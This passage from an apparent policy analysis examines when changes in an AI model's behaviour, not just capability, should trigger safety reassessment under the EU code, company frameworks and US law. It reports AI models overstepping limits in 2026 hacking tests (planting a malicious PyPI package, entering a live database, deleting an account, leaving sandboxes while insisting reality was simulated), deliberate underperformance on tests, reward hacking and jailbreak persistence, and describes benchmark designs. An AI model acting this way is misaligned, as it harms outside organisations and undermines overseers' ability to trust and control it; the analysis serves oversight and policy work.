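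Propensities have less influence on what the developer decides after a reassessment. Under the code, every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, and it can choose whether to include propensities as well. A fall in honesty could therefore lead to a full reassessment that leaves the model in the same tier. The developer must consider its findings about behaviour when it decides whether to accept the risk, but the code leaves open how much weight to give them.

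### When a new version counts as similarly safe

A developer can avoid some work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It then doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question, for example. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a new version might qualify for biological weapons but not for loss of control. Under Appendix 2.2, the new version must meet three conditions:

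- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new version scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk to a material degree, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has increased.

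The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous abilities, where a lower score means a less able model, but it is awkward for behaviour. Read literally, it would count a lower score on an honesty test in the new version's favour, even though that score means the model is less honest. A sensible developer would measure the rate of dishonesty instead.

The less honest coding assistant would more clearly fail the condition about known differences, because its rise in false reports is a difference in propensity that could well make it harder to control. But the condition covers only differences the developer knows about, so if nobody had measured false reports, the developer could truthfully write that it knew of no difference. The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model, but this margin helps only if the developer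 measures the behaviour.

The rules for choosing a reference model are stricter. The reference must be a single version, and it must normally have had a full assessment with an acceptable result. A version that had only quick tests can't serve as the reference for the next one, so small changes in honesty can't easily build up over a series of lightly checked updates.

Models that were on the market before the code appeared on 10 July 2025 are an exception. A developer can use one as a reference without a full assessment, as long as it knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception is more of a weakness for behaviour than for capability. For example, an OpenAI model from early 2025, before the company had a release test for sycophancy, may have been measured well on biology but poorly on sycophancy.

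### Does more sycophancy create a systemic risk?

If an update makes a popular chatbot much more flattering, the developer's duties under the code depend on whether flattery can create a systemic risk. The AI Act's wording suggests that it usually can't. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Flattery doesn't require such abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues increased sycophancy in models that were far from the frontier, with as few as 8 billion parameters.

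The chapter's drafters also favoured a narrow scope. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers and were worried that the Act's training-compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models; they weren't trying to exclude bad behaviour. But if the Commission followed their advice, it would be harder to argue that a fault found in small models creates a systemic risk.

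On the other side, the Act's definition refers to a model's reach and to harm to public health. Samwald and colleagues include public mental health among the examples that developers must draw on when listing possible risks, and treat the number of users as a possible source of risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* also counts public mental health among the possible systemic risks. Flattery in a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT could reach many vulnerable people.

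However, a risk to public mental health must still meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. In the code, being specific to high-impact capabilities is an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, while growing with a model's reach is only a contributing one. A regulator could try to meet the essential requirement by arguing that frontier abilities make flattery more dangerous. An advanced model can remember what a user said last month and defend a delusion with good arguments, whereas a weaker one might soon lose track of the conversation. This is plausible, but the regulator would need evidence that more capable models do more harm at the same level of flattery.

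The code's category of harmful manipulation doesn't fit well either. It covers strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The flattering GPT-4o had no target, and no one has shown that its flattery was strategic.

A modest rise in sycophancy therefore probably doesn't require a reassessment under the code. A large rise in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might, but the developer judges this first, and it has an interest in avoiding a reassessment. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, and this uncertainty makes it harder to tell when a rise in sycophancy requires a reassessment.

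An update that makes a model flatter its users could also lead to a reassessment after it has harmed someone. Signatories must report a death to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days, even if the model contributed only indirectly. A serious incident is also one of the grounds for updating a Model Report, so the developer might then have to re-examine the model's behaviour.

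The Commission has not yet tightened the Act's other rules for chatbots that give emotional support. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, reports that the Commission singled out self-help therapy chatbots for close monitoring in its May 2026 review of banned and high-risk uses of AI, but proposed no amendment.

### OpenAI's narrower wording

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the EU code and California's law on advanced AI. Its rules for updates follow the code's structure but mention behaviour less often.

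| | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| General reason to update a Model Report | The case for accepting the risks is materially weaker | The same |
| Example of a relevant change in the model | A material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | A material change in capabilities |
| When no change in the model excuses the six-monthly update | Capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged | Capabilities are materially unchanged |
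| Quick tests | Signatories will run them at suitable trigger points | OpenAI may run them from time to time |

The clearest difference is in the six-monthly update. The code lets a developer skip it if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". OpenAI considers it unnecessary if the model's "capabilities have not materially changed". Under OpenAI's wording, a change in propensities or affordances wouldn't require an update, and neither would a small gain in capabilities.

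Suppose OpenAI retrained a model in March, making it less honest but no more capable, and also gave it access to users' email. When the six-monthly update was due, the code's exception for unchanged models would not apply, because a propensity and an affordance had both changed. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could skip the update.

OpenAI may still take behaviour into account. It promises to update a report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting a model's risks has materially weakened, and a fall in honesty could provide those grounds. The rule mentions capabilities only as an example. OpenAI also describes the document as a public summary of its framework for the code, so the full version may be closer to the original wording. As a signatory, the company has in any case committed to the code's own terms. The summary still suggests what staff will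 look for when they decide whether a model has changed.

OpenAI's provision for light-touch evaluations is broader. The company may run them when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed. The results help it decide whether to add safeguards or update a Model Report. The provision would have covered the GPT-4o update, because it applies to the release of any updated model, whether or not the model's abilities have changed. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run these evaluations, and doesn't specify that they will test behaviour.

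The framework's risk tiers also give little weight to propensity. For loss of control, they mostly describe how well a model could deceive people or evade monitoring. Two models equally able to evade monitoring could be in the same tier even if one evaded it every day and the other never did. OpenAI calls the framework's tiers exploratory, except for the parts on AI self-improvement.

OpenAI also calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and its public framework has no tiers for it, although the code requires tiers for all four named risks. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, because the harm often comes from organised campaigns such as election interference. That argument is reasonable for influence operations, where the danger depends on who is using the model, but weaker for flattery, which testers can measure before release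 by giving the old and new versions the same conversations.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's limit of one in two on the MASK honesty test puts a number on a propensity. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the code with xAI's Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, the version in which xAI set this limit.

An update that raised the dishonesty rate from 0.10 to 0.45 would stay within this limit, but under the code a change that large would be a strong reason to check the safety justification. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would break the limit, although chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

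A limit on dishonesty also doesn't meet all of the code's requirements. xAI has signed the safety chapter, so it must define its tiers for loss of control in terms of capabilities. It could add its dishonesty limit to a tier, for example by accepting a higher rate of dishonesty in models that can't carry out long tasks on their own. This would reflect the danger better than a single limit for every model, because a dishonest model with few abilities has fewer ways to cause severe harm.

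### Substantially modified models in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act does not define this phrase, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model is different enough to need a new report.

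A developer could therefore count changes in behaviour or consider only capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses as its framework under the California law, has no explicit test for substantial modification. Its rules on updating Model Reports apply only to models covered by the EU's AI Act. For other models, the nearest equivalent is a provision for light-touch evaluations, which OpenAI can use to decide whether a change needs more attention.

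The California law focuses on catastrophic risk, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Harm from flattery would normally be spread over many separate conversations, so it would be hard to fit this definition. The law does require a developer to report an incident in which a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That duty begins only after the model has acted, whereas a reassessment could reveal the tendency before release.

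New York lawmakers revised the RAISE Act to follow the California law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will probably leave developers with similar freedom to decide which updates matter.

### Consumer protection

Consumer protection law can apply to a flattering chatbot without any finding that the model is highly capable or could cause a catastrophe. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and other companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They warned that the outputs might break state laws and asked the companies to test for them before releasing models to the public. The letter is not binding, but its request comes closer to a reassessment trigger for sycophancy than anything in the California law.

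The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, began its own investigation of AI developers in 2026. A law of this kind could apply to an update that made a company's claims about its product false. For example, a company might advertise an assistant that gives candid feedback on business plans, then retrain it to praise almost all of them. The assistant's abilities would be unchanged, but customers would no longer get what the company promised. The company would have a legal reason to check for that change before release, although a regulator would normally act only after customers had complained.

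## When a capability gain matters more, and when a behaviour change does

Company frameworks and the EU code treat changes in behaviour differently, partly because their drafters had different harms in mind. A simple model of harm shows when such a change matters as much as a gain in ability:

expected harm = opportunities × chance of a harmful act × chance that the act succeeds × severity

Opportunities are the occasions when the model could do harm, and their number depends on affordances such as users, tools and permissions. Propensity is the chance that the model acts harmfully on a given occasion. The chance that the act succeeds depends mostly on capability. Severity is the average damage from a successful act. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference of AI scientists, describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding how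 severe and how likely a potential harm is. The formula splits likelihood into three parts because an update can change each separately.

Suppose a company's coding agent does a million tasks a month. It tries to get around a restriction in one of every 10,000 tasks. A fifth of those attempts succeed, and each success costs $5,000 on average.

| Version of the agent | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attempts | Monthly harm |
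|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20% | 20 | $100,000 |
| Twice as inclined to try | 200 | 20% | 40 | $200,000 |
| Twice as likely to succeed | 100 | 40% | 40 | $200,000 |
| Both | 200 | 40% | 80 | $400,000 |
| Ten times as inclined, but unable to succeed | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | $0 |

Doubling an agent's propensity to attempt a harmful task adds as much expected harm as doubling its success rate, unless the agent can't succeed at all, in which case its propensity makes no difference.

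An agent's success rate and its rate of misbehaviour do not have the same room to grow. An agent that succeeds one time in five can become at most five times as successful, but one that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 could misbehave a thousand times as often and still do nothing wrong in nine tasks out of ten. Capability has more room to grow in a model that almost never succeeds, where going from a 0.1% success rate to 50% multiplies the harm by 500. Gains in capability therefore tend to matter most when a model is just becoming able to do something dangerous. Once it succeeds fairly often, further increases in harm would come mostly from changes in its behaviour and its opportunities.

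The formula is a simplification. A more capable agent usually gets harder tasks and wider permissions, so one update can raise several terms at once. An average also counts a thousand small losses the same as one loss a thousand times as large, which people who worry about catastrophes have good reasons to reject.

### Attackers who can try again

Some people set out to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. Someone like this can repeat a request after a refusal and may need only one useful answer. If the model complies with a chance p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

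1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of compliance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Halving the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1% halves the risk for ordinary users who ask once. If a million of them each asked a question that could draw a harmful answer, 10,000 would get one instead of 20,000. But an attacker with 100 tries still succeeds 63% of the time. The change only slows the attacker, who now needs 69 tries instead of 35 for an even chance of success.

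The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so a refusal doesn't change the chance that the next try succeeds. This may not be true. In the extreme case, a model would always comply with 2% of requests and always refuse the rest, so repeating a refused request would never work. Attackers can get around this by rewording the request, and they may learn from each refusal, which could make later tries more likely to succeed than the formula implies.

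If an update makes the model's instructions for an attack twice as likely to work, a persistent attacker's chance of doing harm doubles, even if the attacker was already nearly certain to get the instructions. This is a good reason to watch capability most closely where the danger is deliberate misuse.

Refusals still matter when they are nearly perfect or when the attacker has few tries. If a developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, cutting the compliance rate from 2% to 1% nearly halves the attacker's chance of success, from 18% to 10%. A collapse in refusals also matters. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests would have helped almost anyone on the first try if nothing else had blocked the request.

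### Unable, or able but not inclined

A developer can justify releasing a model by arguing that it is unable to do serious harm, or that it is able but not inclined to. In the formula's terms, the first argument is that the chance of success is close to zero, and the second is that the model acts harmfully so rarely that the expected harm is acceptable.

Suppose a company accepts the risk of its model breaking into well-defended computer systems because the model cannot do it. An update that makes the model more reckless does not affect that reason. But if the model can break in, and the company relies on it not to do so without permission, the same increase in recklessness weakens the case for accepting the risk.

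A capability delta can weaken both arguments. It can make an unable model able, and it can also lower the propensity that a company can afford in a model that is already able:

highest acceptable propensity = acceptable harm ÷ (opportunities × chance of success × severity)

If the company with the coding agent accepts $100,000 of harm a month, it can tolerate at most one attempt per 10,000 tasks. After an update that doubles the success rate, the limit falls to one per 20,000. The agent behaves exactly as before but no longer meets the standard, and a rule that covered only behaviour would miss this.

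Developers rely on tests to show that a model can't do a task, but a model with a stronger tendency to underperform on purpose could fail tests of tasks it can do. GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. An increase in that tendency doesn't make the model more capable, but it gives the developer less reason to trust the results. Sehwag and colleagues consider testing for capability alone a blind spot, partly because models may have hidden abilities.

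Most developers of advanced models combine the two arguments and add safeguards. Google's framework gives propensities more weight at its higher capability levels.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. All four took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to break into a target machine and find a secret piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

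In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by planting malicious code in PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model opened an account with a disposable email address and published a package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages. One leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter a company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

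Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation, although it could recognise the evidence against this. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions.

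Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point in the run, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of those replays.

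Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that it had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. In replays from that run, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised this.

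An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, also broke into an outside system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Its stopping may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. A persistent attacker is likely to succeed eventually if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Similarly, if the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would probably have stopped within 130 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

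To compare models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. A set of ordinary software tasks required the model to break out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
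|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model that Anthropic compared, yet it acted harmfully in the hacking exercise only two-fifths as often as Mythos 5. If these rates carried over to real use, its harmful acts would have to be about two and a half times as successful or as damaging as Mythos 5's to cause the same expected harm. There is good reason to doubt that they would carry over, because the exercise used software to try to elicit bad behaviour, and the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

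Another test separates behaviour from skill more cleanly. Anthropic recreated part of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, but made the security flaws easy to exploit so that the test measured whether a model was willing to attack. None of Anthropic's production models attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

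Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it much more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. Nothing in its account suggests that the two versions differed much in hacking skill, so comparing their capabilities would probably not have given a reason to prefer the first.

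The models' behaviour was one cause of the incidents, but Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It changed its view of the models' part in them after its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

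Better isolation would also not have prevented a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Developers sell agents for work that often requires the internet, so they can't rely on isolation as a substitute for good behaviour.

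### What flattery does to users

A sycophantic answer usually does far less damage than a break-in, but chatbots have many more opportunities to give one. Experiments suggest that sycophancy does affect users, though the average effect is fairly small.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models side with users. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

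The researchers then tested the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

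In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the answers separately from their content. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how people judged the conflict or how willing they were to repair it. An update that makes a model sound friendlier without making it agree more may therefore do little harm of this kind.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of a typical update. One chatbot endorsed people's actions and the other disapproved, whereas an update usually makes a model somewhat more likely to endorse them. Suppose an update raises the share of affirming answers from 50% to 60%. One conversation in ten then changes, so willingness to repair a relationship falls by about 0.05 points on average instead of 0.5. No individual would notice an average shift that small. But across ten million such conversations, people would get an endorsement instead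 of a challenge in a million of them.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison and followed people for longer. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no effect on intellectual humility.

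They also ran a separate study of 1,099 people. Compared with talking to a neutral chatbot, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot, which may have made people more self-critical. However, Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read a neutral answer as quiet approval, so a neutral chatbot may itself be mildly sycophantic. The two teams also asked different questions, and neither result refutes the other.

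Longer exposure doesn't always produce measurable harm. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues that found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

These trials could reveal little about rare, severe harm. If an update seriously harmed one user in a million, a product with 500 million users would harm 500 people, but a trial with 1,364 participants would almost certainly include none of them. The evidence on such cases comes from reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, about half of them from the users themselves. Of these, 102 involved delusions. The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 59 cases and challenged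 them in three. People who report harm are not a representative sample, and some would have become ill without a chatbot, so these figures don't show how common the problem is or how much of it sycophancy causes. But they are a reason not to treat a small average effect as proof that an update is harmless.

### Persuasive ability and actual influence

Persuasion shows even more clearly that the same ability can do good or harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies, and one model,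 GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for them. Every model would have proved persuasive in a capability test, but the harm each could do depended heavily on its honesty and refusals.

High ability also doesn't guarantee lasting influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, compared with 7.3 points for expert human persuaders. At a later follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

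In these conversations, the AI was openly trying to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a hidden change in an everyday assistant. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

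After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. In terms of the formula, the covert chatbot had the ability and the inclination to persuade, but probably few good opportunities.

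This is some of the best evidence that a harmful change in behaviour can have little effect in normal use, though it applies less well to sycophancy. The covert chatbot could act only when one political subject came up, and then it had to argue against the user's view. A sycophantic chatbot can agree with users about almost anything, and many users like that. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

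Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that turning general persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. A successful covert campaign would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence isn't conclusive, but it counts against assuming that every gain in persuasive ability brings a matching rise in harm.

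### The case for putting capability first

Google and OpenAI start from capability because it determines the most harm a model could do. A capability gain also makes any existing fault more dangerous. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion from the cybersecurity incidents, warning that misalignment in more capable systems could cause more extreme harm.

As a model becomes more capable, gaps in its abilities do less to limit the harm it could cause. A change in behaviour alone could make GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates at its Critical level in cybersecurity, much more dangerous.

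Supporters of a capability trigger can also argue that a gain in ability is harder to undo than a change in behaviour. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with about 200 examples. Removing an ability is harder because the skill that lets a model attack software also helps defenders find flaws in it. The argument is strongest for models whose weights are public. Anyone can fine-tune such a model to refuse less, at little cost, while giving it a new dangerous ability is usually much harder, so the claim that the model is able but not inclined to do harm is very weak assurance against misuse.

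This difference is smaller when a company keeps the weights private, because it can withdraw an update whether the problem is a new ability or worse behaviour. But it must first notice the problem, and bad behaviour can stay hidden for a long time. One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic also couldn't identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though later models showed less of it. Restoring the old version also doesn't undo harm, such as a leaked database or a decision that a user made on bad advice.

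### Wide reach and product review

Cheng and colleagues argue that everyday behaviour should be taken seriously. In their view, sycophancy is a distinct and unregulated category of harm that chatbots can spread on a huge scale, and developers have little incentive to reduce it because users like it. They suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before release.

The point about incentives is particularly strong. A company usually learns quickly if an update makes its model worse at programming, because customers complain. Users who like flattery may not complain about it, and may even give it higher ratings, as they did with the GPT-4o update. The point about scale is weaker on its own, because reach multiplies whatever harm each conversation does, and experiments have produced different estimates of that harm.

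Even people who accept that flattery does harm can reasonably want a different team to deal with it. OpenAI took a similar view of persuasion, and the people who drafted the EU code's safety chapter wanted its duties to stay narrow. A team that assesses the risk of biological weapons has limited time and could do that job worse if it also had to examine every change in tone. Adding up small harms until they equal a catastrophe can also hide how much more easily a society recovers from the small harms.

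This is a good argument about who should review a change, but the change may still need review. The ordinary product process approved the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. This division of work is safe only if product reviewers have their own tests and the power to stop a release.

Behaviours are also hard to sort into everyday and catastrophic ones. The choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 depended largely on which was more pleasant to use, a typical product question, but it affected how the model behaved when a hacking task became impossible. A habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence produces bad answers in a chatbot without tools, but it can lead to a break-in if the model is an agent with internet access and strong hacking skills. A company could leave changes in praise and tone mostly to product reviewers, but changes in honesty, recklessness or respect for restrictions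 should also go to the people who assess severe risks, at least for models that can do serious damage.

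## How changes in behaviour and capability are measured between versions

Product reviewers and risk assessors can act only on measured changes. The basic method is to give the old and new versions the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the results. The hard part is finding tasks that represent how people will use the model, or what a determined attacker could get it to do, and then judging the answers consistently.

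| Method | What testers put in | What they get out | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick benchmarks | Tasks with known answers | A score to set beside the reference model's | Strong models all score near the top |
| Full elicitation | Expert time, tools and a version that rarely refuses | An estimate of the most the model can do | It is slow and can still miss an ability |
| Fixed prompt sets | The same prompts for both versions | The rate of one behaviour | It covers only the situations in the set |
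| Automated audits | A short description of a scenario | Conversations with scores from another model | The model may notice that the scenario is artificial |
| Replayed conversations | Real users' earlier conversations | A forecast of rates in real use | It misses rare failures |
| Expert conversation | Hours of open-ended talk | Impressions and examples | It gives no rate and is hard to repeat |
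| Searches for differences | Both versions' answers or activations | A list of possible changes | Many are trivial, and real ones can stay hidden |

### Quick benchmarks and fuller elicitation

Developers usually start looking for dangerous abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes how developers compare a new model with one they have already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release, they can conclude that its biological risk is acceptable too. They may run only part of each benchmark at first, then run the rest if the scores come close to a level of concern.

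A comparison between versions is fair only if both models get the same prompts, worked examples and tools. Testers also have to ask each question more than once, check that the new model didn't see the questions in training, and find out whether a low score means the model can't answer or refuses to. Even then, a general benchmark measures dangerous skills only indirectly. Developers use general benchmarks because abilities tend to improve together, but old benchmarks may miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer.

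If benchmark results are inconclusive, testers move on to fuller elicitation. They work with a version of the model that rarely refuses, try better prompts and tools, and may train the model further on the dangerous task. Experts identify bottlenecks, the skills that would-be attackers usually lack, such as laboratory technique. If the model can supply all of these, testers may run a trial in which novices work through a mock version of an attack's main steps, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

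A score from any of these tests is a lower bound on ability, because a failure may come from a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Users may also find better techniques within months of release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests developers could treat results as valid for a limited time.

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, and the bound can be looser for one version than for another. Suppose two versions can both solve 60% of a set of tasks, but testers who know the old version well get it to solve 55% and the new one only 45%. They would report a ten-point fall in ability when ability had not changed.

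Tests also become less sensitive to gains once models score near the top. The standard formula for test-taking is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where P is the chance of a correct answer, σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply P changes with ability. If a is 1 and ability rises by one unit, a model that scored 50% on a test will score 73%. On an easy test where it scored 98%, the same gain raises its score only to 99.3%, which a developer could easily put down to chance. A test that is far too hard is almost as insensitive, because a score of 2% rises only to 5.3%. Developers therefore need new tests as models improve.

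*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a formula of this kind to estimate ability instead of relying on raw scores. It tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, on hazardous chemistry and biology. Knowledge rose within every family, but resistance to repeated attempts to extract harmful help changed in different directions across families. A developer who tracked only knowledge would have learned little about how well each new model resisted these attempts.

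### Fixed sets of prompts

The simplest way to measure a propensity is to send both versions the same prompts and count how often each shows the behaviour. For sycophancy, testers can ask a factual question plainly, then ask it again with a user's mistaken belief attached. The increase in errors measures how much the model defers to the user. Honesty tests such as MASK similarly compare answers with and without pressure to say something false. Refusal tests need both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

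Testers also need to know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Many companies use such filters, and Jin and colleagues found that in the most extreme case they silently dropped 78.6% of requests. If a company changed its filter and its model in the same week, an outside tester could easily attribute the filter's effects to the new model.

Fixed prompt sets can be poor guides to ordinary use. OpenAI has long tested new models on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the results of these tests with what happened after release. For types of prohibited content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, the tests had correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall only 54% of the time, which is close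 to chance. One likely reason is that the prompts come from the weak spots of older models, and a new model can have different ones.

### PropensityBench: choices under pressure

PropensityBench tests models that use tools on a fixed set of 5,874 tasks. Sehwag and colleagues made the tasks by combining each of 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses, threats to replace the model and hints that nobody is checking its actions. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or gathering resources. In each task, the safe tool always fails and the instructions forbid the harmful one.

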